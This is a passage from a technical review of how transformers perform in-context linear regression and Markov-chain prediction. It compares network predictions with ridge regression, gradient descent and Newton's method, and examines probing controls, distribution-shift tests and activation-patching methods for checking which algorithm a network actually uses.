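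Whether ridge regression and gradient descent can agree depends on how much the inputs vary in each direction. In coordinates where XᵀX is diagonal, its entry s for a direction measures that variation. In that direction, ridge regression falls short of the least-squares weight by a fraction λ/(s + λ), and k gradient steps from zero fall short by (1 − 2αs)ᵏ. If s is the same in every direction that the data cover, some choice of α makes the two fractions equal, and the rules agree everywhere. The rules coincided at first because a single pair covers only one direction. With both pairs, s is 2.62 in one direction and 0.38 in the other, so one gradient step can no longer match ridge regression exactly, though it can come close. With α = 0.15, the squared distance between their weights is 0.08, compared with 1.6 between ridge regression and least squares.

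### Matching trained transformers

Akyürek and colleagues applied both measures to a 16-layer transformer trained on sequences of 40 pairs, with inputs of dimension 8 and no noise. They compared it with least squares, ridge regression, one gradient step on all the examples, a single pass of gradient steps taken one example at a time, and the average of the three nearest neighbours. For almost any number of examples, the network agreed with least squares to within 0.01 on both measures, after division by the dimension. The other rules fitted considerably worse, and nearest neighbours fitted worst.

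Eight noiseless examples determine the weights, so from the eighth example on, every method that fits the data exactly makes the same predictions. The comparison is therefore informative only with fewer examples, where the network's predictions matched those of the shortest weight vector that fits the data. This vector is also the Bayesian best guess as the noise goes to zero, because the true weights came from a Gaussian centred on zero.

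The experiments with noise test the Bayesian reading more strictly. Akyürek and colleagues varied the noise variance σ² and the weight variance τ², and looked for the ridge penalty λ that best described the network's predictions. In every case it was the Bayes-optimal value, σ²/τ². Theory fixed that value in advance, so the match is stronger evidence than a good fit with a freely chosen λ would have been.

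On noiseless data, the algorithm that best matched a transformer's predictions depended on the network's depth: a single gradient step for one layer, ridge regression for two to four, and least squares for eight or more. Akyürek and colleagues note that the gradient step did not fit the one-layer network well in absolute terms, so it may only be the closest of several wrong candidates. The ridge result is also ambiguous because the comparison did not test taking several gradient steps on the full data. Like ridge regression, that method falls short of least squares most in the directions where the inputs vary least, so a network that runs an iterative method and stops early could look like ridge regression.

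A network's size can also rule out a particular way of computing a function. Networks with hidden vectors of only 16 and 32 numbers made ridge-like predictions in 8 and 16 dimensions. The matrix-update construction by Akyürek and colleagues needs space that grows with the square of the dimension, so these networks evidently used a method that needs less space.

### Which prior do the predictions imply?

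These networks saw a fresh weight vector in every training sequence. Raventós and colleagues instead trained networks on finite lists of vectors and compared two Bayesian estimators, the weighted average of the listed vectors and ridge regression. The inputs had 8 dimensions, each context had up to 16 examples, and the noise variance was 0.25.

With few tasks, continued outer training moved the network's predictions toward the list average, as expected, because the list average has the lowest possible training loss. Above a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), training on more sequences from the same list instead made the predictions more like ridge regression, even though the list average would have had a lower training loss. Raventós and colleagues therefore call this behaviour non-Bayesian with respect to the training tasks, though it is still close to Bayesian for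 the wider Gaussian distribution from which they drew the list.

The two candidates differ most on tasks that are not on the list. Raventós and colleagues tested networks on such tasks by using weight vectors at points between two stored ones. At the midpoint, a network trained on 2⁵ tasks did as badly as the list average, while one trained on 2¹⁵ did as well as ridge regression.

With 2¹⁰ tasks, it fell between the two. To test whether this was because the network stores a blurred version of the list, Raventós and colleagues replaced each stored vector with a small Gaussian cloud, whose width they tuned for the best results on new tasks. The network still did better than this third rule at intermediate numbers of tasks. The comparison therefore excluded three plausible rules for these networks but didn't identify the right one.

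The threshold also depends on the network and its training. For a smaller transformer, it was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and a stronger penalty on large weights lowered it. An auditor who knew only the number of training tasks could not predict which rule a network would use.

Gibson and colleagues extended the method to networks that output probabilities. They used Markov chains with ten symbols and compared the network with four Bayesian predictors. Two of these recognise a stored chain, and two estimate frequencies from the context. Within each pair, one predictor uses only how often single symbols occur, and the other uses which symbol follows which. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the extra loss, in nats, from using the network's probabilities when the predictor's are correct. They averaged it over an equal mix of training chains and new chains, because the two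 kinds of predictor can make similar predictions on training chains.

The boundary between recognition and estimation was at about 94 chains. The later drift back to recognition occurred with up to roughly 7,000 chains, a figure Gibson and colleagues extrapolated. When there were many chains, some networks matched both single-symbol predictors, because both predictors give all ten symbols nearly equal probabilities. As in the regression example, the test could not distinguish candidates with such similar predictions.

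### Comparing layers with steps

Methods that converge to least squares give the same final predictions, but their intermediate predictions differ. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared these with the predictions at each layer of a transformer. They trained a 12-layer network on noiseless regression in 20 dimensions, froze it, and fitted a new linear readout to the residual stream after each layer to get that layer's predictions. They then ran known algorithms on the same data and, for each layer, found the number of steps after which an algorithm's errors were most similar to the network's.

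The main rivals were gradient descent and iterative Newton, a method that builds up an approximate inverse of S = XᵀX by repeated multiplication:

Mₖ₊₁ = 2Mₖ − MₖSMₖ, with weights wₖ = MₖXᵀy.

In any one direction, a gradient step multiplies the shortfall from least squares by a constant factor, while a Newton iteration squares the shortfall. If the factor is 0.9, gradient descent takes 44 steps to bring the shortfall below 1%. Newton's method, starting from a shortfall of 0.9, takes six iterations, because 0.9⁶⁴ is about 0.001.

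From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer of the trained network made about as much progress as three Newton iterations. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match each layer's predictions grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. By the last few layers, the predictions were essentially the same as those of least squares.

Fu and colleagues then tested uneven data, on which the two methods differ most. The inputs had a variance of 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the other half. The directions were chosen at random for every sequence, so no correction fixed in the network's weights could even out the variances. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge, but the transformer still matched Newton's method after 21 iterations, the same number as on even data. The transformer's twelve layers could not have done this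 by taking one ordinary gradient step each.

This is good evidence against plain gradient descent in these networks, but it does not show that they run Newton's method specifically. The steps of BFGS, which also estimates the curvature of the error as well as its slope, corresponded to the layers just as steadily. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that the network approximates some second-order method of this kind. They also acknowledge later work by Vladymyrov and colleagues (2024), who found a variant of gradient descent that can imitate iterative Newton. Fu and colleagues prove that a transformer can run Newton's method, but the proof does not describe what the trained network does, because their construction performs one iteration per layer and the trained network advanced about three times as fast.

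*Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) describes the convergence of standard transformers as "reminiscent of iterative algorithms", but says it is unclear whether findings about algorithms in simplified models apply to standard transformers.

The choice of measure can also create a false match. Fu and colleagues used cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. After the single pair in the worked example, least squares, ridge regression and the gradient step all have a cosine similarity of 1 with one another, although their predictions differ. The choice seems not to have affected Fu and colleagues' findings, since they report the same pattern with ordinary distances.

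Average error can also mislead. Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on the same task, and its error curve resembled that of Newton's method stopped after five iterations. But when they presented earlier examples again as queries, the LSTM was more accurate on recent examples than on old ones, while five Newton iterations were equally accurate on both. This recency bias suggests that the LSTM updates on one example at a time, which fits its limited memory.

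### Equal predictions from different mechanisms

Even if a network's predictions perfectly match those of an algorithm, the network may be running a different one. The Markov-chain networks trained on many chains use an induction head to pool what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol, which is the best way to predict unfamiliar chains. Gibson and colleagues also built a small network that cannot form an induction head. It turns every neighbouring pair of symbols into a vector, averages these vectors, and computes the next-symbol probabilities from the average and the current symbol. When they trained it on enough chains, and the vector had room for all 10 × 10 transition probabilities, its loss approached the same optimum. An observer could not then tell from the predictions alone which network looks up matching positions and which summarises the whole sequence.

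Networks with the same architecture and training may also differ. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a transformer that calculates the least-squares answer directly, using layer normalisation, a standard rescaling of the activations, to do the division in the formula. In one of several training runs, the network apparently did not divide this way, but its test error was low. The paper concludes that different types of solver may produce the same estimate. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gives a related construction that obtains the closed-form answer with masked linear attention, a simplified kind of attention that researchers more often use to build gradient steps.

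The true rule may also be missing from the list of candidates. Garg and colleagues chose some of their comparison methods, such as nearest neighbours, because they might be easier for a transformer to encode than least squares. That is a sensible way to choose candidates, but it can't show that the list is complete.

In *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, Zhang and Cao (2026) prove that a single attention layer trained to classify points by imitating one step of ordinary gradient descent converges to *normalised* gradient descent instead. With the loss they use, a gradient step weights each example by how badly the current model classifies it. Softmax attention forces those weights to sum to one, which amounts to dividing the gradient by the loss. From a starting point of zero, the loss is exactly 1, so the first step is the same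 under both rules. As the loss falls, only the ordinary steps shrink. An experimenter who expected ordinary gradient descent because it was the training target, and who tested only the first step, would therefore confirm the wrong algorithm.

### Tests outside the training distribution

If a network computed least squares, it would do so on any data. Rescaling the targets tests this for almost all the candidate algorithms at once, because least squares, ridge regression with a fixed λ, gradient descent from zero and Newton's method all give predictions proportional to the targets. Multiplying every y in the context by ten should therefore multiply the prediction by ten and the squared error by a hundred.

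Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) ran this kind of test in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*. They trained 12-layer transformers on noiseless polynomials of one variable, with inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1, then tested them on larger coefficients. The table gives the mean squared errors on straight lines for the transformers and for kernel ridge regression, which is ridge regression on transformed inputs. The last column gives the error of always answering zero, calculated from the distribution of the coefficients.

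| Coefficients between | Transformer | Kernel ridge regression | Always zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 0.000009 | 0.00002 | 0.44 |
| −2 and 2 | 0.04 | 0.00009 | 1.8 |
| −5 and 5 | 4.3 | 0.0007 | 11 |
| −10 and 10 | 27 | 0.002 | 44 |

Over this range, the error of kernel ridge regression grew by a factor of about 100, as expected for a rule whose predictions scale with the targets. The transformer's error grew by a factor of about three million. The transformer was the more accurate of the two on in-distribution data, so comparing them only there would not have revealed this problem.

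The architecture is part of the cause. Standard transformers normalise the residual stream just before the readout, which keeps the vector below a fixed length. Naim and colleagues prove that this puts a fixed upper limit on the predictions, whatever the input. Least squares has no such limit, so no network with this normalisation can match it on all data sets. But when they trained a network without the final normalisation, its error still rose sharply on larger coefficients. They also found that attention can concentrate on a few examples under such shifts, so that the rest of the context has little influence.

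Naim and colleagues conclude that the usual view of in-context learning as a built-in regression algorithm is doubtful, because a real algorithm would not fail so abruptly. Their results rule out an exact, general-purpose implementation, but a network could still approximate least squares with components that are accurate only over the range used in training. A Bayesian learner could also fail outside that range. If its prior covers only coefficients between −1 and 1, it treats a coefficient of 5 as impossible, and nothing in training determines what it should predict in that case. Range is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the failure persisted when Naim and colleagues rescaled each sequence's targets before giving them to the network and reversed the scaling afterwards.

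*Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* (2025) comes to a similar conclusion from tests with shifted inputs. Inputs like those in training also produced a characteristic spectrum in the network's internal representations, while unfamiliar inputs did not, and the presence of this spectrum correlated strongly with low loss. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) interprets these findings as a sign of memorisation rather than an algorithm. This interpretation is too strong if memorisation means stored answers, because networks of this kind predict accurately for weight vectors they have never seen. The range of data on which their method works does seem to be tied to training.

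Attacks are another way to find data on which two learners disagree. Zhang and Cao cite Anwar and colleagues (2024), who looked for changes to the input that would make a transformer's regression predictions wrong. Attacks that worked on one transformer transferred poorly to classical algorithms and to transformers trained from a different random starting point. If all these learners computed the same function, an attack on one would work on the others. Networks that agree with least squares, and with each other, on ordinary data can therefore differ on data chosen to mislead one of them.

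*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* gives conditions under which a trained model succeeds on regression tasks that had zero probability in training. The tasks lie in low-dimensional subspaces, and the test subspace is rotated relative to the training one. If the training tasks come from a union of several subspaces, the model can generalise to every angle between them. The proof covers a single layer of linear attention, a much simpler model than the transformers that failed the tests on larger coefficients.

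## Can an inner learner's weight estimate be read from the activations?

Researchers have recovered weight estimates from the activations of small regression networks, but this doesn't show that the networks computed them. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small model trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. If a probe can do this, the quantity is *decodable*. However, a powerful probe may be computing the estimate from examples that the network has only stored. A weak probe may also miss an estimate that the network holds in an unexpected form.

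### Building the probe

The experimenter generates many regression sequences, each with a new weight vector, runs the frozen network on them, and records the residual stream h at every layer and position. They also calculate the weight estimate that a candidate algorithm would produce after n examples, such as the least-squares weights ŵₙ. They then fit a probe, a map f from h to ŵₙ, by minimising the average of ‖f(h) − ŵₙ‖². The simplest choice is a linear map, f(h) = Ah + b. A common score is R², the share of the variation in the target that the probe explains. It is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that always predicts the average.

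The score is only meaningful on sequences the probe was not trained on. If h contains 512 numbers, a linear probe can fit the targets of 513 sequences exactly, whatever those targets are. Activations from the same sequence also resemble each other, so they should not be split between the training and test data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which applies probes to language models' written reasoning, splits its data by question for this reason.

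The probe's target has to be the running estimate ŵₙ, because early in the sequence the examples do not yet determine the true weights w. Suppose the task has four dimensions and no noise. After two examples, least squares recovers only the part of w that lies in the plane of the two inputs, and this part accounts on average for half of w's squared length. A probe for the true weights could then reach an R² of at most 0.5, even if the network held a perfect least-squares estimate. As with the comparison of predictions, the informative positions are those with too few examples to determine w, here the first three.

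### What appears at which layer

Akyürek and colleagues probed a transformer trained on four-dimensional regression for two quantities, Xᵀy and the least-squares weights. Their probe takes a weighted average of the activations across positions and passes it to either a linear map or a two-layer network with 512 hidden units. The position weights are learned but are the same for every input, so they show where in the sequence the probed quantity is stored. Akyürek and colleagues trained a separate probe for every layer and every number of examples.

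The probe could not decode either target accurately at the input, but it could decode both deep in the network, Xᵀy from about layer 7 and the weights from about layer 12. For the first four examples, it relied mainly on the position of the latest y, and after that it drew evenly on the later y positions. This makes sense for the weights, because four examples determine them and every later position can hold the same answer.

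The order in which the targets appear suggests a calculation in stages, but it does not favour either the least-squares formula or gradient descent. The formula multiplies Xᵀy by (XᵀX)⁻¹, so a network that follows it needs Xᵀy first. Gradient descent from zero also begins with a multiple of Xᵀy and only approaches the least-squares weights later.

The two targets also overlap. Xᵀy equals XᵀXw, and XᵀX is close to n times the identity matrix when n is large, so Xᵀy alone reveals much of w. For normally distributed inputs, a linear map from Xᵀy explains a share n/(n + d + 1) of the variance in the true weights. In four dimensions, that is 80% after 20 examples and 89% after 40. A probe for the weights has to explain more of the variance than this to show that the network has computed more than Xᵀy.

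Gibson and colleagues faced a similar overlap in their Markov-chain networks. In the networks that recognise stored chains, the prediction depends on an internal vector that could encode either the chain's identity or how often each symbol follows each other symbol in the context. Each can be partly inferred from the other, so Gibson and colleagues trained comparison vectors to encode one or the other and measured how much a linear decoder could recover from them. The network's vector held more information about the chain's identity than a vector optimised for the statistics would, but no more about the statistics than a vector optimised for identity would. They concluded that the network's vector represents the chain's identity.

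Akyürek and colleagues found that the two-layer probe beat the linear one on both targets. This weakens the match with their hand-constructed transformers, which store the weights in fixed entries of the hidden vector, where a linear probe could read them exactly. The trained network may encode the same estimate nonlinearly, or it may encode only the quantities needed to compute the estimate, with the probe doing the last part of the calculation. Akyürek and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary.

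### Following the estimate through a loop

In *Looped Transformers Are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2023) applied the same kind of probe to a transformer that uses a single layer repeatedly. Before each iteration, the network adds the original input to the previous result. Gradient descent also applies one rule repeatedly to its latest estimate, so an experimenter can look for the estimate after each iteration of the network.

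The task had 20 dimensions and up to 40 examples, and the probe had 64 hidden units. In an ordinary 12-layer transformer, both Xᵀy and the least-squares weights were easiest to decode around layer 10 and harder in later layers. The last layers only have to produce a prediction, so they can overwrite the estimate. Probing only the final layer would therefore underestimate what the network had computed.

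In the looped network, the probe's error fell with each iteration. We would expect this if the network refines an estimate step by step, but both gradient descent and Newton's method do that. The falling error for Xᵀy is harder to explain, because gradient descent uses the same Xᵀy at every step. The overlap between the targets may be responsible, since a better estimate of w also makes Xᵀy easier to predict.

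Yang and colleagues trained a new probe for each iteration, so the falling error does not show that the estimate stays in the same format. A stricter test would fit one probe at a single iteration and apply it unchanged to the others. If the same layer updates the same estimate each time, that probe should stay accurate.

### When the probe does the regression

In the earlier regression example, the points (1, 2) and (2, 5) give a least-squares weight of (1×2 + 2×5)/(1² + 2²) = 2.4. Suppose a network has copied the numbers 1, 2, 2 and 5 into one position without computing this weight. A linear probe cannot apply the formula, because it cannot multiply or divide the stored numbers. A two-layer probe with enough hidden units and training data can learn to approximate the formula, so its success would show only that the network had kept the data.

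This concern is realistic for the experiment by Akyürek and colleagues. Forty examples in four dimensions amount to 200 numbers, and the residual stream in their main experiments has 512 dimensions. The network could store the whole data set at one position, or just XᵀX and Xᵀy, and their two-layer probe might compute the weight estimate itself.

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, observed a similar problem in a small transformer trained on two arithmetic tasks. Each input contained three numbers, a, b and c, and a marker for the task. One task required a mod 29 and b mod 31, and the other required a mod 29 and c mod 23. For each task, linear probes found only the two remainders it required, but nonlinear probes also reliably decoded the irrelevant one.

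### What the controls rule out

Akyürek and colleagues trained a second transformer on data in which every weight was always 1, then probed it on data with random weights. The probes were significantly worse at recovering Xᵀy from this network, so the original result depends on what the network learned in outer training, not only on the architecture and the probe. But a network trained with every weight fixed at 1 can predict y by adding up the entries of x, without storing the earlier examples. The regression network does have to store them, so the gap between the two could reflect stored data instead of a stored estimate.

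The control in the looped-transformer experiment is weaker, at least as Yang and colleagues describe it. They trained the probe on problems whose weights were all 1, then tested it on problems with random weights. Once there are enough examples to determine the weights, the least-squares target in this training data is always a list of ones. The probe can't learn how the activations vary with the target, so it would fail on random weights even if the network encoded a perfect estimate.

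Probing the input layer tests whether the probe can solve the task from the raw examples. Akyürek and colleagues take its poor accuracy there as a sign that its success in later layers is not trivial. However, the probe's input is a single weighted average across positions. At the input layer, only five numbers in this average depend on the data, while two examples already contain ten numbers. The probe is therefore bound to do poorly there, and it could do better in later layers simply because attention has gathered the examples into one position. *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2024) uses a fairer baseline, a linear decoder that receives all the examples side by side. A two-layer probe should likewise be compared with a two-layer decoder that receives all the examples.

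Training a probe on random targets measures how much it can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced this control for ELMo, a language model that represents each word in a sentence as a vector. Their probes had to identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary had the same randomly chosen label wherever it appeared, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang call the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task *selectivity*.

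| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Two-layer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two-layer, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large two-layer probe was hardly more accurate than the linear one on the real task but much better at memorising. Cutting it to 10 hidden units made it more selective while barely reducing its accuracy. Layers can also rank differently on selectivity than on accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second. Claims about the layer at which a quantity appears may therefore depend on how easily the probe can memorise from each layer.

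*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to this method because the best strategy for the random task is pure memorisation, which may make the task trivial and unlike natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can contribute to success on random labels, because its own method was the least selective probe even though the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels, which removes the need to tune the probe's size for selectivity.

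In regression, random targets rule out less. The inputs practically never repeat, so a probe that memorises random targets gains nothing on new sequences. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) fits linear probes to 4,500 number sequences to read the difference that the model has to add to the last number, and fits control probes to the same data with shuffled targets. If the probes score high on the real targets but not on the shuffled ones, they have found a genuine relationship rather than just overfitting. But a probe that calculates the difference itself from numbers stored in the activations would also pass this test, because shuffled targets cannot be calculated from those numbers.

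A closer counterpart to the random-label control would be to train the probe to predict the result of a regression that is irrelevant to the network's task. This could be the least-squares weights for mismatched pairs, with x₁ paired with y₂, x₂ with y₃ and so on. If the probe does its own regression from stored examples, it should predict these weights about as well as the real ones. If it predicts only the real ones well, the network has probably done at least part of the computation. An untrained network of the same design provides another baseline, since a network with random parameters can also preserve the data. None of these controls shows that the network uses what the probe finds.

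### Estimates that a probe can miss

A more limited probe produces fewer false positives but is more likely to miss a real estimate. A linear probe can still read weights held in rotated coordinates, but it can miss weights encoded nonlinearly. In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) trained 25 small transformers on the one-dimensional task y = wx, with w between −0.75 and 0.75. Some encoded w² instead of w. When positive and negative values of w are equally likely, w and w² are uncorrelated, so a linear probe for w would find nothing in a network that encoded only w².

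They solved this by making the target flexible and keeping the probe linear. They look for a combination a₁w + a₂w² + … + aₖwᵏ that a linear map can read from the activations. Because only the target is flexible, the probe cannot do the regression itself from stored examples, whereas a two-layer probe can. Larger networks often encoded w linearly, while smaller ones often did not encode it at all. In the best networks, w became easier to decode along the sequence as the predictions improved. We would expect this if the networks were using w, but more examples could also improve decoding and prediction independently.

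A probe that reads one position at a time would also miss a ridge solution that the network stores as one coefficient per example. A probe that averages over positions might miss it too if each position stores its input and its coefficient separately, because the average of their products can't be computed from the average input and the average coefficient.

Some networks may have no weight estimate to find. Kantamneni and colleagues illustrate this with a single example, (x₁, y₁), and a query x₂. A network can calculate y₁/x₁, which is the weight w, and multiply it by x₂, or it can calculate x₂/x₁ and multiply that by y₁. With the example (2, 6) and the query 5, the first method gives 3 × 5 and the second gives 2.5 × 6. Both equal 15, but only the first method calculates w.

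The same choice exists in higher dimensions. The ridge prediction for a query x is

xᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

Multiplying from the right produces the weights w first, then applies them to x. Multiplying from the left produces a transformed query, z = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x, and the prediction is Σyᵢ(xᵢ·z). Attention can compute this kind of sum directly from the examples without forming w, so a probe for z might succeed even if a probe for w fails. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) looked for a similar quantity in transformers trained to predict sequences from linear systems. Linear probes recovered inputs multiplied by a regularised inverse matrix, and did so better in later layers.

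Mittal and colleagues tested whether networks need explicit task parameters. They compared ordinary transformers with networks in which the query could not attend to the examples. These networks had to compress the examples into a short vector before making a prediction. In most tasks, a linear probe could accurately read the true parameters from this vector, even though the networks were not trained to encode them. Yet the ordinary transformers predicted slightly better on data similar to the training data. Accurate predictions are therefore no reason to expect a weight estimate in the activations.

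Outer training can make the estimate explicit. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) trains the network to output the weight vector w itself. It notes that most earlier work showed transformers predicting y through an implicit gradient step, without predicting w. But this changes the training task, and an auditor usually has to take the network as it is. If probes for w fail, the auditor can still follow the predictions from layer to layer, as Fu and colleagues did, because that method does not require the network to store a weight estimate.

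## Does the network use the estimate that a probe finds?

A probe can read an estimate that has no effect on the network's output. To test whether the network uses the estimate, experimenters change the activations so that the probe reads a different one, then check whether the output changes to what the candidate algorithm would predict from it. Such changes have steered some small regression networks and language models as predicted, but have failed in others where the probe was accurate. The test can give a false negative if the probe is badly fitted, or a false positive if the change creates activations the network would not normally produce.

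### What the output should do

In the earlier regression example, the points (1, 2) and (2, 5) give a least-squares weight of 2.4 and a prediction of 7.2 at x = 3. The points (1, 1) and (2, 2) give a weight of 1. In activation patching, an experimenter runs the network on both data sets and copies activations from the second run (the *donor*) into the first (the *base*). If the patched activations encode the weight and the network uses it, the prediction at x = 3 should fall from 7.2 to 3. If it falls to 5, the patch has changed something that affects the prediction, but the network is not simply multiplying the query by the patched weight.

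The position of the patch also matters. At the query, the activations may already contain the answer, so a patch could also produce a 3 by copying the donor's answer. Earlier positions cannot contain the answer, because they cannot attend to the query. A patch there has to work for every later query, so a weight of 1 should give 3 at x = 3, −1 at x = −1 and 10 at x = 10.

Even then, the patch may have carried over the donor's raw examples instead of an estimate. Narrower patches reduce this risk. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) use three patches, each stricter than the last, in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*.

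- The *full residual patch* replaces the whole residual vector h at one layer and position with the donor's. It copies everything stored there, so success shows only that something in the vector matters.
- The *subspace patch* replaces only the part of h that lies along the k directions in which activations vary most. If the columns of U are these directions, the new vector is h + UUᵀ(h′ − h), where h′ is the donor's vector.
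- The *probe-inverse patch* makes the smallest change to h that gives the probe the donor's reading. For a linear probe that reads one number with weights a, raising the reading by δ requires a change of δa/‖a‖². Everything at right angles to a stays as it was.

### Language models on hidden Markov models

Dai and colleagues used these patches on pretrained language models that had to predict symbols from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step.

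Dai and colleagues first compared predictions. They gave 12 openly available models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, sequences of up to about 4,000 symbols from 75 sources. Each source had four hidden states. The sources differed in how random the moves between states were (five levels), how random the symbols were (five levels) and how many different symbols there were (two, four or eight). One source produced a constant string, which most of the models failed to continue, so the researchers excluded that source from the later analysis.

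They compared the models with several candidate algorithms:

- *n-gram* methods predict from the last n symbols. A linear version adds up a contribution from each symbol, and a non-linear version can give every combination of symbols its own prediction.
- *Spectral* methods count single symbols, pairs and triples, and turn the counts into matrices that update a belief state.
- *Baum–Welch* repeatedly re-estimates the source's probabilities until they stop fitting the sequence better.

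With longer contexts, most models came close to an ideal predictor that knows the source's true probabilities. No candidate algorithm matched the models on every source at every length. Dai and colleagues ruled out Baum–Welch because it was accurate after very few symbols, while the language models improved gradually. But they gave Baum–Welch the number of hidden states, which the language models didn't have, so the case for ruling it out is weaker than it looks. The linear n-gram, non-linear n-gram and spectral methods remained as candidates.

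They then probed Qwen-3-1.7B, which has 28 layers and 2,048 numbers in its residual stream. For the probe, they reduced the activations to a few leading principal components and used ridge regression to read a candidate's belief from them. For the patches, they took 1,024 pairs of sequences whose beliefs favoured different states, and counted how often the patched model's top prediction was the one the donor's belief implied.

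Two kinds of source gave different results. In the kind Dai and colleagues call belief-dominated, the hidden state changes slowly and each symbol carries little information about it, so a good predictor has to combine many symbols. In the kind they call observation-dominated, the latest symbol almost identifies the hidden state, so a *bigram* predictor, which uses only how often one symbol follows another, is nearly optimal.

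All three patches steered the model in both settings when they targeted the ideal predictor's belief. Bigram predictions were also easy to decode in both settings. Patching them steered the output nearly as well as patching the ideal belief in the observation-dominated setting, but had almost no effect in the belief-dominated setting. Anyone who relied on the probe alone would have concluded that the model uses bigram statistics in both.

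In the belief-dominated setting, the ideal belief was already decodable in the first three layers, but even the full residual patch failed there. In OLMo-2-1B, one of the weakest models on these tasks, the belief was highly decodable, but patching failed altogether. After the last layer, a full residual patch reproduces the model's own output for the donor sequence, so a failure there means that this output does not follow from the belief even without any intervention.

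### Where the source is now, and how it works

These experiments tested whether the model uses a belief, which is not quite the same as testing whether it contains an inner learner. Dai and colleagues distinguish the *belief*, an estimate of where the source is now, from the *operator*, the learned rule for predicting from the symbols. For a linear n-gram method, the operator is a weight matrix W fitted to the sequence so far, and the belief is Wz, where z encodes the last n symbols. For a spectral method, the operator is the set of matrices that update the belief.

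The belief changes with every symbol. The operator stabilizes as the sequence grows, because it estimates fixed properties of the source. A network trained on a single source, like that of Shai and colleagues, needs only the belief, so only the operator is specific to learning from the context.

Dai and colleagues patched beliefs but only probed operators, so they did not directly test whether the network uses the operators. The probe evidence is also limited because each probe saw sequences from only one source, so the fitted operators differed between sequences mainly through sampling noise. A probe that ignored the activations and always returned the average operator would also have had a fairly low error. The error did fall as the probe used more principal components, which suggests the probe was reading something from the activations. A direct test would change the operator, keep the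 recent symbols the same, and check whether the predictions follow the new operator.

The belief patches have another weakness for the n-gram methods, because their "belief" Wz is already a prediction of the next symbol. In the late layers, where the patches worked best in the belief-dominated setting, patching this belief is hard to distinguish from inserting an answer directly.

Among the candidates that learn from the context, n-gram beliefs steered the model most effectively across the two settings. Dai and colleagues conclude that language models seem to use "gradient-descent-like approximations" based on a limited window of recent symbols. Their evidence supports the window better than it supports gradient descent. They calculated the n-gram beliefs for the main comparison by ridge regression, so the success of these beliefs does not show that the model arrives at its rule by gradient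 descent.

They also checked for use without patching. They trained a one-layer transformer on a single source with three hidden states, and fitted a probe R that reads the last eight symbols from its activations. Theory gives the best linear map from those symbols to a prediction. Applying R and then this map gave almost the same weights as the network's readout, so the network's output depends on the activations in nearly the way the theory predicts. But this network had only one source to predict, so it could store the rule in its weights during outer training.

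### When the probe points in the wrong direction

When a full residual patch works but a probe-inverse patch fails, the probe may be at fault. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) show this in *Pretty Linear Liars*, using two settings where they knew a usable direction existed.

The first was the transformer that Shai and colleagues trained on a source with three hidden states. The correct prediction for any belief about this source can be calculated exactly. Emneby and colleagues fitted one linear probe by ordinary least squares and others by ridge regression. They then changed the activations so that each probe's output became a new belief, and measured the squared difference between the network's output and the prediction that this belief implies.

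The second case was the language model Llama-2-7B and the birth years of people born in the twentieth century. They swapped the component of the activations along the probe's direction between two people and checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to the other person's.

For comparison, they used *distributed alignment search*, which trains directions by gradient descent so that swapping the components along them changes the output as required. This method does not use decoding accuracy. The angles in the table are measured from the directions it found.

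| Setting and method | Reading error | Intervention error | Variance along the direction | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-state source, no penalty | 0.0001 | 0.21 | 0.00000001 | 90° |
| Three-state source, ridge | 0.004 | 0.002 | 5.1 | 29° |
| Three-state source, alignment search | 0.003 | 0.002 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B, no penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 85° |
| Llama-2-7B, ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26° |
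| Llama-2-7B, alignment search | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

On the three-state source, the unregularised probe read the belief about 40 times more accurately than the ridge probe, but its intervention error was about 100 times larger. In Llama-2-7B, intervening with the unregularised probe gave the same error as leaving the activations unchanged.

The cause is a division by variance. Along each principal direction of the activations, the probe's weight is

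c / (s + λ/n),

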